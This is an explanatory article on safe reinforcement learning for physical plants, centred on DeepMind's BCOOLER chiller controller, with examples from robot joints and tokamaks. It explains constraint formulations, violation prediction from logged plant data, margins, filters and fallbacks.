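# Safe reinforcement learning in physical control: predicting constraint violations, and the margins, filters and rules added when prediction fails

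## Reinforcement learning in a plant that has operating limits

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from a numerical score, the *reward*. At each step, the program receives a description of the situation, the *state*, and chooses an *action*. The situation then changes, and the program receives a reward that measures how good the step was. The aim is to collect as much reward as possible over many steps, including reward that arrives long after the action that led to it. Engineers have tried the method on the cooling plants of large buildings, robot arms and experimental fusion reactors. All of these have operating limits, which are values that a temperature, flow, pressure or position must not go past. A plant can break its limits even when the reward is high, and in a cooling plant the search for reward tends to push the plant towards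 them.

### Policies, values and data

The product of the learning is a *policy*, a rule that maps the latest sensor readings to an action. In a cooling plant the action is a set of commands to the equipment, and a natural reward is the energy the plant consumes with a minus sign in front, so that more reward means less energy. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, the best policy is the one that maximises the expected value of

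$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count.

Many methods derive a policy from an *action-value function*, $Q(s,a)$, which gives the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. With a good estimate of $Q$, the program can compute the value of each available action and take the one with the highest. The function is useful because an action with a high immediate reward can lead to lower rewards later. For example, switching off a chiller saves power at once but may leave the building short of cooling an hour later.

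The estimate of $Q$ has to come from experience. A program can gather experience by trial and error, acting on the plant and recording what follows, or it can learn from *logged data*, the records from another controller. These approaches are usually called online and offline learning, and an offline program cannot gather further samples (Rawat, 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*). If the earlier controller never tried a command, the log contains no evidence of what that command does.

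A working plant allows little of the trial and error that would fill the gap. Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues (2022) list the reasons in *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning*: a careless experiment can overheat a critical facility, the owners want savings soon and must agree to any exploration, and readings arrive only every five minutes or every hour. A reading every five minutes gives about 300 examples a day.

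### How a chiller plant works

A water-cooled chiller plant moves heat out of a building through two separate loops of water. In the first loop, pumps send chilled water around the building, where it picks up heat from the air in the rooms, and back to the chillers, which work like large refrigerators. The refrigerant in a chiller absorbs heat from the chilled water, a compressor squeezes the resulting gas, and the heat passes into the second loop, which carries condenser water. The condenser water flows to outdoor cooling towers, where fans draw air across it and some of it evaporates, cooling the rest.

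*WaterSense at Work* (2023), a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency, gives typical temperatures. Chilled water leaves the chiller at 38 to 45°F and returns 10 to 20 degrees warmer. Condenser water enters the chiller at 80 to 85°F and warms by a similar amount. The weather limits how far a cooling tower can cool the condenser water, because evaporation alone cannot bring it below the *wet-bulb temperature*, which depends on the air's temperature and humidity. In cold weather, some plants can produce chilled water without running the compressors, which is called free cooling.

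In most plants, a *rule-based controller* runs this machinery. Its hand-written rules, called the sequence of operations, are based on past experience and basic physics. They determine when each machine starts and stops, and they give it *setpoints*, which are target values for a lower-level controller to reach. For example, the rules might give a chiller a setpoint of 44°F, and a simple feedback loop then adjusts the compressor until the measured water temperature matches.

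Good rules are hard to write because a fixed rule makes the same trade-offs in all conditions, while the best combination of setpoints changes with the weather, the building's load and the condition of the equipment. For example, colder condenser water reduces the chillers' power use, but the tower fans must run faster to produce it, and fan power grows with the cube of fan speed.

### BCOOLER

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, replaced those fixed rules with a learned policy. The team came from DeepMind, Google and Trane, which supplies building management systems. It ran its controller, BCOOLER, at two working sites, where it used about 9% and 13% less energy than Trane's rule-based controllers. One site was a university chiller plant serving several campus buildings, and the other was a commercial building with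 shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

Every five minutes BCOOLER takes in 50 sensor values and returns an action with 12 dimensions. The reward is the negative of the energy the chiller plant used during those five minutes. At one of the sites the 12 dimensions were these:

| Command | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| Chilled water temperature setpoint (one for each of three chillers) | 40 to 52°F |
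| Chillers running with compressors | 0 to 3 |
| Cooling towers running | 1 to 3 |
| Cooling tower water temperature | 40 to 100°F |
| Condenser water flow | 700 to 5,400 gallons per minute |
| Condenser water pumps running | 1 to 3 |
| Chilled water differential pressure | 12.5 to 20 psi |
| Chilled water pumps running | 1 to 3 |
| Chillers in free cooling | 0 to 3 |
| Chilled water temperature in free cooling | 42 to 52°F |

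BCOOLER recommends setpoints to the existing building management system rather than driving this equipment directly. The management system applies its own safety checks and can alter a recommendation before passing it on. The rule-based controller stays in control until an operator flips a switch to accept the recommendations. Rawat calls the arrangement supervisory, meaning that the learned policy adjusts the targets of a controller that the building's operators already trust.

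BCOOLER learns from both logged records and cautious trial and error. The team started with less than a year of records from the rule-based controller and retrained the model daily as new data came in. About 5% of the time, the policy picks an action to learn from the result, but these actions must pass the same checks as any other.

BCOOLER's core algorithm resembles one that Google had already used to cool its data centres. It is not clear whether that earlier system counts as reinforcement learning. Chervonyi and colleagues list a 40% cut in Google's data-centre cooling energy among the applications of reinforcement learning. Rawat declines to count it until a public primary source establishes that the controller used reinforcement learning and not some form of predictive control. The evidence for BCOOLER is stronger because its designers published the algorithm and the trial design.

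### Limits on commands and limits on readings

Luo and colleagues gave BCOOLER 83 limits to respect, and 59 of them concern its own commands. A simple example from their paper is

$$a_1 \le 42$$

where $a_1$ is the temperature setpoint of one chiller. This is an *action constraint*. The policy itself produces the number, so software can compare it with 42 before sending it and throw the action out if it is too high. Neither the weather nor the accuracy of any model comes into it. The team could therefore guarantee that BCOOLER would never recommend a setpoint above the bound.

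The remaining 24 limits concern what the sensors will read afterwards. The paper's example looks almost the same on the page:

$$\max(\theta_1, \dots, \theta_{T_c}) \le 45$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the reading of a particular temperature sensor at step $t$, and $T_c$ is the *horizon*, the period ahead during which the limit must hold. This limit is an *observation constraint*, and none of the readings it covers exists yet when the controller chooses an action. The controller can only predict the highest of those readings for each action it might take. BCOOLER does this with a set of neural networks trained on plant data, predicting 15 minutes ahead, or three steps.

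Weather is one reason why the prediction is hard. Chervonyi and colleagues use a standard formula for the water that leaves a cooling tower, which in simplified notation is

$$T_{\text{out}} = T_{\text{in}} - e\,(T_{\text{in}} - T_{\text{wet bulb}})$$

where the fraction $e$ depends on the pump and fan speeds. Suppose that water arrives at 95°F and that the speeds make $e$ equal to 0.6. With a wet-bulb temperature of 65°F the water leaves at 77°F, and with a wet-bulb temperature of 75°F it leaves at 83°F. The commands are identical and the readings are six degrees apart.

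The building's load also varies with sunshine, occupants and equipment, and in a commercial building it can change quickly. Earlier actions can limit later ones. Chillers must not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so a choice made at noon can rule out the obvious remedy at one o'clock.

A setpoint may not match the reading that a limit applies to, even when both concern the same water. At one point the sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, where the 45°F limit applied. When the chiller's setpoint was 45°F, the main sensor therefore read 43°F. BCOOLER learned this difference from data and set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the main sensor to the 45°F limit.

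Luo and colleagues correctly present this as an efficiency gain. According to EPA, a chiller works more efficiently when the temperatures of its two water loops are closer together, so warmer chilled water saves energy. But the episode also shows that a policy with this reward will run the plant at its limit if nothing prevents it. When the temperature is already at the 45°F limit, any error in the warm direction is a *violation*, meaning a reading beyond the limit.

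The team designed BCOOLER to satisfy the observation constraints when its prediction model was correct. The model was not always correct, so the team knew it could not promise to prevent violations. Luo and colleagues list the difficulty of always predicting which actions will cause violations among the project's main challenges, and report that they had to add heuristics, hand-written rules from engineering knowledge, to reduce the number of violations further. The approach was workable only because the sites could tolerate a small amount of violation of the observation constraints, though not of the action constraints.

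*A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025), a later study, reports a similar problem in a comparison of learned and rule-based chiller controllers for an Australian university. The learned controller was more efficient, with a mean coefficient of performance (cooling delivered per unit of energy) of 8.81 against 8.03. But it broke the lower limit on part-load ratio, the share of a chiller's capacity in use, more often than the rule-based controller did. The breaches were short and happened when the campus needed very little cooling. The researchers left a fix to future work.

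### The same distinction in a robot joint and a plasma

A robot arm's controller commands torques or accelerations, but the limit that matters is often on a joint's position. A joint that moves at speed $v$ and can brake at a rate $b$ needs a distance of $v^2/2b$ to stop. With braking of 10 radians per second squared, a joint moving at 1 radian per second needs 0.05 radians to stop, and one moving at 2 radians per second needs 0.2. A joint 0.1 radians from its limit and moving toward it is still within the limit at either speed, but at the higher speed no permitted command can keep it there. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Viability-Preserving Passive Torque Control*, call such a state feasible but non-viable.

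Robotics has an advantage here because the braking formula is short and engineers know it in advance. They can use it to work backwards from the position limit to the accelerations that respect it, which turns an observation constraint into an action constraint. *Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints* (2020) does this for a reinforcement learning policy by mapping the network's output into a range of accelerations that will not lead to a violation.

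The conversion gets harder as the physics gets more complicated. To keep a robot arm from striking itself, Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on 3 million simulated braking runs. It judged 99.27% of test states correctly, which is very accurate but doesn't guarantee safety. BCOOLER's plants had neither a formula nor a simulator accurate enough to generate such runs.

In a tokamak, a controller can stay within its voltage limit and still lose the plasma. A tokamak is a fusion device that confines hot plasma in a ring with magnetic fields. If the plasma is elongated, any vertical drift grows exponentially unless a controller corrects it. In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to set the voltage on the coil that makes the correction. A fixed formula scales the policy's output, a number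 between −1 and 1, to between −180 and 180 volts, so no output can break the voltage limit, but this scaling doesn't keep the plasma in place. In one campaign under the machine's ordinary control, 95 of 251 discharges ended in a disruption, an abrupt loss of the plasma, and runaway vertical movement accounted for 77% of the identified causes. In tests on the real machine, the policy had control only within a preset window of each discharge, and the normal control system handled the rest.

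The values applied to the plasma can also differ from the commanded ones. In *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning*, Choi, Nam and Seo (2026) simulated a reactor the size of ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France. They kept the policy's current setpoint between 10 and 16 million amperes and limited how much it could change in each half-second step, but let the applied values vary around the commanded ones. The energy stored in the plasma then depended on the applied values and the plasma's own response.

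### The order of the work

When an engineer prepares to run a learned policy on a real plant, the action constraints mostly require careful bookkeeping, while the observation constraints take most of the effort. The first step is to turn a facility manager's sense of what is acceptable into inequalities, each with a sensor, a bound and a horizon. These inequalities define what a *violation predictor* must learn. Given a state and a proposed action, this model estimates the worst reading over the horizon.

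The engineer then has to find out where the predictor fails, because that determines which protection to use. A *margin*, the distance kept between the predicted reading and the limit, absorbs moderate errors. An *action filter* uses the prediction and the margin to check each proposed action, and rejects or alters unsafe ones before they reach the equipment. When errors are too large for any sensible margin, the engineer needs *heuristic safeguards*, such as the rules Luo and colleagues added, and a *fallback*, the controller or action that takes over when operators or automatic checks reject the learned policy. A trial on the live plant comes last, because records of the old controller's behaviour are a poor guide to how often a new policy will cross a limit.

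## Writing the limits down so that a controller can use them

Facility managers can quickly tell from a set of readings whether something is wrong, but find it much harder to list in advance everything that could go wrong. The managers at BCOOLER's two sites had never had to make such a list. Luo and colleagues worked out BCOOLER's 83 limits with them and with Trane over many discussions. Gaps in the list matter more for a learned policy than for hand-written rules, because the policy searches through combinations of settings that nobody has tried, and nothing stops it from breaking an unlisted limit.

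### Choosing a sensor, a bound and a horizon

The team stored the limits as inequalities in a configuration file for each site. Every observation constraint had to compare a single sensor reading that BCOOLER's actions could affect with a bound, which could be a fixed number or a formula containing other readings. The violation predictor had to estimate the highest reading over the horizon for an upper limit, or the lowest for a lower limit.

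To fit a request such as "don't let the water get too warm" to this pattern, the engineer has to make several decisions. One is which sensor to use, since two sensors on the same water can disagree, as they did by 2°F in BCOOLER. The bound must also be in the sensor's units. Luo and colleagues found sensors whose units differed from those of the constants in the constraints. A bound of 45 meant as Fahrenheit, for example, would never take effect on a sensor that reports in Celsius.

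How far ahead the controller must predict depends on the equipment. A change in water flow takes effect within about five minutes, but before switching off a chiller, the controller must predict whether the remaining ones can provide enough cooling for two hours. Limits on how evenly the chillers share the running time apply over several weeks. The team did not let BCOOLER control the order in which chillers start and stop because that would have required predicting several weeks ahead.

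Some bounds move with conditions. The most complicated one in the paper is

$$t_1 \le \min\Big(h_3,\; 3+\max\big(h_1,\; \min\big(l_1,\; l_1+\tfrac{h_1-l_1}{h_2-l_2}(o_1-l_2)\big)\big)\Big)$$

where $t_1$ is a measured temperature. The other symbols are a mixture of readings and values that the facility manager chose, some of which may change over time. Luo and colleagues give no numbers, so suppose that $o_1$ is the outdoor temperature and that the manager has set $h_1=42$, $l_1=50$, $l_2=60$, $h_2=80$ and $h_3=48$.

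The innermost part is then a straight line that falls from 50 to 42 as the outdoor temperature rises from 60 to 80, or 0.4 degrees for each degree outdoors. The inner "min" and "max" keep the result between 42 and 50 when the outdoor temperature is below 60 or above 80. The formula then adds 3 and caps the total at 48.

| Outdoor temperature $o_1$ | Straight line | Kept between 42 and 50 | Plus 3 | Bound on $t_1$ |
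|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 54 | 50 | 53 | 48 |
| 70 | 46 | 46 | 49 | 48 |
| 75 | 44 | 44 | 47 | 47 |
| 80 | 42 | 42 | 45 | 45 |
| 90 | 38 | 42 | 45 | 45 |

Water at 47.5°F is therefore within the limit when it is 70°F outside but violates it when it is 75°F. The bound at the time of the sensor reading applies, and on a warming morning it may be lower than when the controller sent the command.

### How strictly a limit applies

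An inequality defines a violation, but it leaves open what the controller should give up to avoid one. Researchers have several ways of writing this down. For a 45°F limit on chilled water, with invented numbers, they look like this:

| Formulation | Instruction to the controller |
|---|---|
| Penalty | Subtract 2 kWh from the reward for every degree above 45°F at each step |
| Budget | Average no more than 3 steps a day above 45°F |
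| Per-step limit | Never exceed 45°F at any step |
| Chance constraint | Stay at or below 45°F all day on at least 95% of days |
| Priority order | Stay at or below 45°F unless that would break a more important limit |

A penalty is the easiest way to add a limit, because it changes only the reward and not the learning algorithm, but its size is hard to choose. *Building Demand Response Control Through Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear Policies* (Sanchez and Cai, 2025) measured the effect in a simulated office of about 100 square metres, where a controller chose the room temperature every 15 minutes. The reward was minus the electricity bill, minus a penalty factor times the number of degrees outside the comfort band. Sanchez and Cai compared this with controllers trained under a limit on violations. The savings below are relative to a controller that minimises energy use, and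 one °C-step is one degree outside the band for one 15-minute step.

| Training method | Cost savings | Comfort violation (°C-steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty factor 0.01 | 26.2% | 155.4 |
| Penalty factor 0.1 | 25.9% | 121.4 |
| Penalty factor 1 | 9.0% | 5.5 |
| Penalty factor 10 | 8.4% | 0.36 |
| Budget, neural networks | 12.3% | 4.2 |
| Budget, linear functions | 16.1% | 1.3 |

Almost all of the change happens between penalty factors of 0.1 and 1. Sanchez and Cai tried ten values in that range, and every value up to 0.4 gave at least 30 °C-steps of violation. The budget did better than a penalty factor of 1 on both measures, but its advantage was modest in the fairest comparison, where both controllers used neural networks. About half of the extra savings came from switching to linear functions.

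Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) explain in *Position* why a suitable penalty is hard to find. The penalty factor sets how heavily violations count against performance, but the engineer wants a particular level of violation and can learn which level a factor produces only by training with it. In one of their examples, at least half of a network's parameters had to be zero, and finding a suitable penalty took seven full training runs.

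Sometimes no penalty per violating step will make the right mode score best. Suppose a plant has a cautious mode that uses 100 units of energy a day with no violating steps, a middle mode that uses 80 with three, and an aggressive mode that uses 40 with six. The owner accepts up to three violating steps, so the middle mode is the right choice. With a penalty of $c$ per violating step, the middle mode beats the cautious one only if $c$ is below 6.7 and beats the aggressive one only if $c$ is above 13.3, so no value of $c$ makes it beat both.

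Ending a run at the first violation also penalizes the controller, which loses the reward from the remaining steps. Chervonyi and colleagues do this for the "hard" limits in their cooling simulator, and allow extra reward terms for the "soft" ones. Their reward is at most 1 per step and their runs last ten steps, so the controller loses up to eight points of future reward for a violation at the second step, but at most one for a violation at the ninth.

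**Budgets.** A budget states the acceptable level directly. Each step has a cost $c_t$, for example 1 if the reading is over the limit and 0 if it is not, and the problem becomes

$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many runs and $d$ is the budget. Researchers call this a *constrained Markov decision process*, after the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of states, actions and rewards. According to Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, it is one of the most popular formulations because the total cost has the same form as the total reward, so that existing methods for estimating one also work for the other.

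A common way to solve it is to use a penalty whose size changes during training. The size is called a *Lagrange multiplier*, $\lambda$, and after each round of training the algorithm updates it:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(C - d)\big)$$

Here $C$ is the average cost under the current policy and $\eta$ is a step size. With a budget of 3 and a step size of 0.1, $\lambda$ rises by 0.5 if the policy averages eight violating steps a day and falls by 0.2 if it averages one. The engineer still has to choose $\eta$, but a poor choice mainly affects how well training works and doesn't change the target. In a test by Ramirez and colleagues, the method reached its target with step sizes that differed by orders of magnitude, but none of those values worked as a fixed penalty.

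A budget limits only the average number of violations, so it can permit long excursions. At one reading every five minutes, a 90-minute excursion is 18 violating steps. One such excursion every six days averages three violating steps a day, which meets a budget of 3 even though a shop full of customers may be too warm for an hour and a half. The plant with three modes shows how optimisation can produce this pattern. Alternating between cautious and aggressive days averages 70 units of energy and three violating steps a day, so it meets the budget and uses less energy than the middle mode, which uses 80.

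*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states explicitly that the budget limits the expected total, so a single run can exceed it. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives an example in which a program can repeat an action that brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage. If damage may average up to 5 units, the best policy repeats the action with probability 5/6 each time. About a sixth of runs then end with no damage, and about a sixth end with 10 units or more. Under a strict limit of 5 units, the best policy stops after five units every time and earns the same average reward.

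**Per-step limits.** A per-step limit applies to every reading, so it rules out long excursions. It suits equipment that a single bad reading can damage. Su, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, report that most limits on electricity grids are of this type, including equipment ratings and storage capacity. For some voltage and power-line limits, a short exceedance is acceptable, and a budget is enough. Similarly, in a cooling plant, it makes sense to use a per-step limit to prevent water from freezing in a chiller, but a budget to limit warm minutes in a shopping centre. The drawback is that a strict per-step limit on a future reading requires certainty about things like the weather.

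**Chance constraints.** A chance constraint accepts some uncertainty and limits how often things go wrong. If $\delta$ is the acceptable probability of failure, it requires

$$P(\text{every reading in the period is within its limit}) \ge 1-\delta$$

With a period of one day and $\delta$ of 5%, a 90-minute excursion every six days is unacceptable, because about 17% of days contain a violation. However, the formula counts a day with one reading slightly over the limit the same as a day with a long, serious excursion.

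Chance constraints are also hard to train with. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies for a humanoid robot and a small drone, and found that using the constraint directly tended to stall learning. They suspect the signal was too sparse, since each run gives only one yes-or-no result. They instead set a very small budget for the expected number of violations. This is valid because the probability of at least one violation cannot exceed the expected number, but it is stricter than necessary. One 90-minute excursion every 100 days affects only 1% of days, but it averages 0.18 violating steps a day, which exceeds the budget of 0.05 that would guarantee a 5% limit.

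In simulation, Mestres and colleagues' robot learned to squat while keeping its base at least 0.4 metres above the ground. With ordinary training, it broke this limit. A penalty worked about as well as their method when its weight was right, but they report that the right weight depended heavily on the task and that it was unclear how to choose it in advance. On the drone, raising the penalties made training unstable. Their method has a mathematical guarantee, but the experiments did not meet some of its assumptions, so the evidence for the method's safety is the low violation rates they measured.

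### What the BCOOLER team chose

Penalties seemed to suit BCOOLER's sites, which could tolerate small violations, but the team found it very hard to get specific penalty values from anyone. A manager would have to say how many kilowatt-hours it is worth using to avoid one degree of excess temperature for five minutes, then answer similar questions for the rest of the 24 observation constraints, including those on flow and pressure. Sanchez and Cai point out that even for room temperature, people differ in what they perceive and tolerate.

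A strict guarantee does not require anyone to weigh violations against energy use, but the team could not give one for readings that it could only predict. It instead applied a limit to the predictions at each step. BCOOLER discards every action whose predicted worst reading breaks a bound, then chooses from the rest mainly by energy use. The facility managers only had to supply bounds in units they already used. The team also measured energy use and violations over a fixed number of minutes, partly because facility managers find this easier to understand than a discount factor.

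### When the limits leave nothing to choose

Limits that are each reasonable can be impossible to satisfy together. Suppose that the condenser loop needs at least 2,400 gallons per minute when two chillers are running, each pump may deliver at most 1,100, only two pumps may run at night because of the noise, and chillers may not be switched on and off frequently. On a hot night with two chillers running, the pumps can deliver only 2,200 gallons per minute, and if the chillers started recently, the controller isn't allowed to turn one off. The conflict appears only in that combination of conditions, so people are unlikely to notice it by reading the list.

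Several times, BCOOLER's checks removed every candidate action at a control step, so it produced none and control went back to the rule-based controller. The team then had to trace which limits conflicted and ask Trane and the managers which ones were necessary.

Limits that were merely too tight were harder to spot, because BCOOLER kept running but saved less energy. The team found them by regularly comparing BCOOLER's decisions with those of the rule-based controller. Several times, the rule-based controller had taken an action that BCOOLER would have chosen if its constraints had allowed it. At other times, both controllers were violating an observation constraint, which suggested that the bound was wrong. In these cases, the team and Trane relaxed the limits.

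The comparison works because the old controller's behaviour shows what the operators have accepted in practice. It is weaker evidence of safety, since a plant can run for years in a way that slowly wears out a pump. Relaxing a limit also lowers the number of violations without any change in the plant, so a violation count means little unless the engineer knows which bounds were in force and when. Such changes are easier to notice with explicit limits than with penalties. Ramirez and colleagues argue that everyone can see a change from 45 to 46, while a smaller penalty factor also relaxes the requirement but can pass for routine tuning.

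### Ranking the limits

Unlike BCOOLER's method, a priority order determines which limit to relax when they cannot all be met. *Cross-Entropy Optimization with Prioritized Constraints* (Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, October 2026) proposes TierCEM, a planning method that uses such an order in place of penalty weights.

TierCEM builds on the cross-entropy method, which finds a good plan by repeated sampling. The program draws many random plans, keeps the best few, and draws the next batch from a distribution fitted to those few. TierCEM changes how the program picks the best:

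1. It removes every plan that breaks the most important limit, then every remaining plan that breaks the second, and so on down the list.
2. If a limit would remove all the remaining plans, the program restores them and keeps those that break that limit the least. It ignores the less important limits in that round.
3. If some plans pass every check, it keeps those that stay furthest from breaking the last limit on the list.

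The plans it keeps in step 2 still satisfy all of the more important limits. Task progress can also be an item on the list.

The researchers tested this on a simulated point moving across a plane. A lane led from the start to the goal, but a forbidden disk blocked it, so the point had to leave the lane or cross the disk. Progress towards the goal always ranked first, and the researchers tried both orders of the lane and disk limits, with 20 random seeds for each. They compared TierCEM with a soft-penalty method that used one weight for both limits, a version with separately tuned weights, and a feasibility-first method that tries to satisfy all the limits before it considers the goal. In each cell below, the first number is for the disk ranked above the lane, and the second is for the reverse.

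| Method | Runs that reached the goal | Runs that broke the more important limit | Runs that broke the less important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TierCEM | 20, 20 | 0, 0 | 20, 20 |
| One penalty weight | 20, 20 | 20, 11 | 12, 20 |
| Tuned penalty weights | 20, 20 | 0, 0 | 20, 20 |
| Feasibility-first | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The feasibility-first method stayed within both limits by never reaching the goal. The method with a single penalty weight reached it, but often by breaking the wrong limit. Changing the weight did not help. At every value from 0.05 to 2, the point crossed the disk in all 20 runs, and at 5 it reached the goal only twice.

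The tuned weights matched TierCEM on these counts, so TierCEM's advantage is that it needs less tuning. The successful weights had a ratio of 25 to 1. With the lane ranked first, 6 of the 20 runs broke the more important limit at 5 to 1, and 15 did at 2.5 to 1. But TierCEM has settings of its own. When the researchers reduced the spread of its random plans from 1.0 to 0.75, it reached the goal in 2 of 5 runs with the disk ranked first and in none with the lane ranked first. In a narrower lane, with the disk ranked first, it succeeded in 2 of 10 runs. These trials used exact distances to each limit, which a controller working from predictions does not have.

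A facility manager will probably find it easier to rank limits than to set a numerical penalty for breaking each one. But a strict ranking ignores the size of a violation. If a pressure limit ranks above a comfort limit, the program will let the building get very hot to avoid exceeding the pressure limit slightly. The manager may need to write two limits for the same sensor, such as a preferred temperature low on the list and an absolute maximum near the top.

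Ranking a limit high also doesn't help when no available action can keep it, as when a robot joint is moving too fast to stop before its position limit. Roldan Sanchez and colleagues repeated the test with a body that had momentum and could brake but not reverse. In one case, the body needed 1.67 units of distance to stop but had only 1.60, so it entered the forbidden disk even though avoiding the disk ranked first. A cooling plant will likewise break its temperature limit if the controller reacts too late, however high the limit ranks.

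## Training a model to predict violations from plant data

BCOOLER's neural networks predict energy use and the worst reading each action would lead to. Fitting the networks to the old controller's records was easy, but teaching them what the controls do was much harder because those records contained little evidence of it.

### From plant records to predictions

Luo and colleagues built the predictor in these steps:

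1. Clean the records. The team found missing values, physically impossible readings, sudden jumps and sensors stuck on one value. They recalculated or inferred what they could and dropped the rest.
2. Choose the inputs. The team kept 50 of the 176 available measurements. With the 12 commands that make up an action, that gives 62 inputs.
3. Compute the correct answers, or *labels*, for 25 outputs. One is the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes. The other 24 are the highest or lowest reading in that time for each observation constraint.
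4. Put the labels on a common scale, by subtracting each one's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Training minimises squared errors, so an error of 50 gallons per minute would otherwise count 2,500 times as much as an error of 1°F.
5. Train ten networks with the same structure. Each starts from different random weights and receives the examples in a different order.
6. Retrain every day with the new data.

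A month of records yields about 10,000 examples. The networks are small, with 128 units in each hidden layer. The team trained ten networks because their disagreement, the *ensemble spread*, indicates how uncertain a prediction is. BCOOLER uses this spread to set a margin.

To see how one label comes about, suppose that the controller sends an action at 10:00 and the plant then records these invented values:

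| Time | Supply water temperature (°F) | Condenser water flow (gallons per minute) | Average power over the last five minutes (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:05 | 44.1 | 2,450 | 410 |
| 10:10 | 45.3 | 2,380 | 400 |
| 10:15 | 44.6 | 2,420 | 390 |

The temperature has an upper limit, so its label is the maximum, 45.3. The flow has a lower limit, so its label is the minimum, 2,380. The energy label is the average, 400. The inputs are the 50 measurements at 10:00 and the 12 commands sent at that time.

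Each label is a reading rather than a yes or no, so the networks remain usable when a limit changes. If the manager relaxes the temperature limit from 45 to 46, only the comparison with the limit changes. The networks can also learn from days without violations, which may be most or all of the record, but they then have to extrapolate to readings worse than any in their training data. *Toward Physics-Guided Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a paper on data-centre cooling, fits a temperature model to records of safe operation and uses it to predict unsafe conditions.

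Neighbouring examples overlap. The peak at 10:10 falls within 15 minutes of the actions at 9:55, 10:00 and 10:05, so it can set the label for all three. A day's 300 examples therefore contain far less information than 300 independent ones would. If an engineer divides them at random into training and test sets, the two sets will contain near-copies of the same examples, and the test error will be misleadingly low.

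The label for 10:00 also depends on the commands sent at 10:05 and 10:10. A network trained this way estimates the worst reading after a given action if the controller that produced the data then carries on as usual. *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) removes this dependence by collecting data in simulators with the commands held constant throughout the prediction period. Each label then reflects a single setting, including the delayed effect of heat stored in walls and water pipes. On a real plant, a controller that holds its commands constant cannot react when a reading starts to climb.

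### Why the labels come straight from the record

A label computed from everything that happened over the period is called a *Monte Carlo* target. The main alternative, *temporal-difference learning*, uses one recorded step and fills in the rest with the network's own estimate. For a reward such as energy use, the target is

$$r_t + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1}, \pi(s_{t+1}))$$

where $\pi(s_{t+1})$ is the action that the policy would choose in the next state. The attraction is that the policy can differ from the controller that produced the data.

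Luo and colleagues chose Monte Carlo targets partly because this advantage is unreliable with logged data. The policy may choose a next action that isn't in the log, and the network's estimate for that action then becomes part of the label. Temporal-difference training would also have been slow, because BCOOLER scores up to 100,000 candidates to choose an action, and computing the targets would need a similar search. Earlier research had found that Monte Carlo targets over a fixed horizon performed no worse.

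The team also considered temporal-difference targets particularly difficult for maximum and minimum readings. One reason is that averaging possible outcomes before taking the maximum can lower the result but never raise it, which is unsafe for an upper limit. Suppose the next reading will be 44°F, and the highest reading after that is equally likely to be 43°F or 47°F. A network that has learned the average predicts a later maximum of 45°F, so the one-step target is the larger of 44°F and 45°F, which is 45°F. But the highest reading over the whole period is equally likely to be 44°F or 47°F, for an average of 45.5°F. Even this correct average does not show that the water reaches 47°F half of the time, so a well-trained model can still miss violations.

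### Records that hardly vary the controls

The rule-based controller that produced the early records always responds to the same conditions in the same way, and many of its commands never changed. Networks trained on these records often predicted from the measurements alone, without using the commands, and still had a low average error.

The following invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that the rule-based controller chooses the chilled water setpoint $a$ from the outdoor temperature $o$, and that the highest supply temperature over the next 15 minutes, $y$, depends on both:

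$$a = 60 - 0.2\,o \qquad\qquad y = a + 0.05\,o - 5$$

Substituting the first formula into the second gives

$$y = 55 - 0.15\,o$$

which doesn't contain the setpoint. A network that learned this formula would predict every record perfectly. When it is 80°F outside, the rule chooses a setpoint of 44°F, and both formulas for $y$ give 43°F. Now suppose that a learned policy considers a setpoint of 52°F. The water would really reach 51°F, but the network still predicts 43°F. With a limit of 45°F, the controller would accept an action that breaks the limit by six degrees.

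Collecting more records of this kind doesn't help, because the two formulas give the same prediction for all of them. Training can't lower the average error either, because it is already zero.

The hidden error is hard to measure on a real plant, where the same conditions can't be repeated with different commands, but a simulator makes this possible. In *Counter-Dyna*, Ruiz de Vargas, Raisch and colleagues (2026) trained a network on five weeks of data from a simulated building with a heat pump, then used it to predict room temperature over a day. For the heat pump commands in the training data, the average error was between about 0.1 and 0.2°C. When the researchers started the network and the simulator from the same point and gave both a new sequence of commands, the average error rose to between about 0.9 and 1.7°C. They considered this good enough for training a policy, but an error of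 that size matters a great deal for a controller that runs close to a limit.

### Testing the response to one command

Because average error did not reveal the problem, Luo and colleagues tested the networks' responses directly. They first used engineers' knowledge and historical data to work out how the plant should respond to a command. For example, engineers said that running too many chillers at low load wastes energy, and the team checked this by comparing records with similar weather. Two chillers used more power than one at a load of about 200 tons (a ton of cooling is about 3.5 kilowatts), but less at 800 tons.

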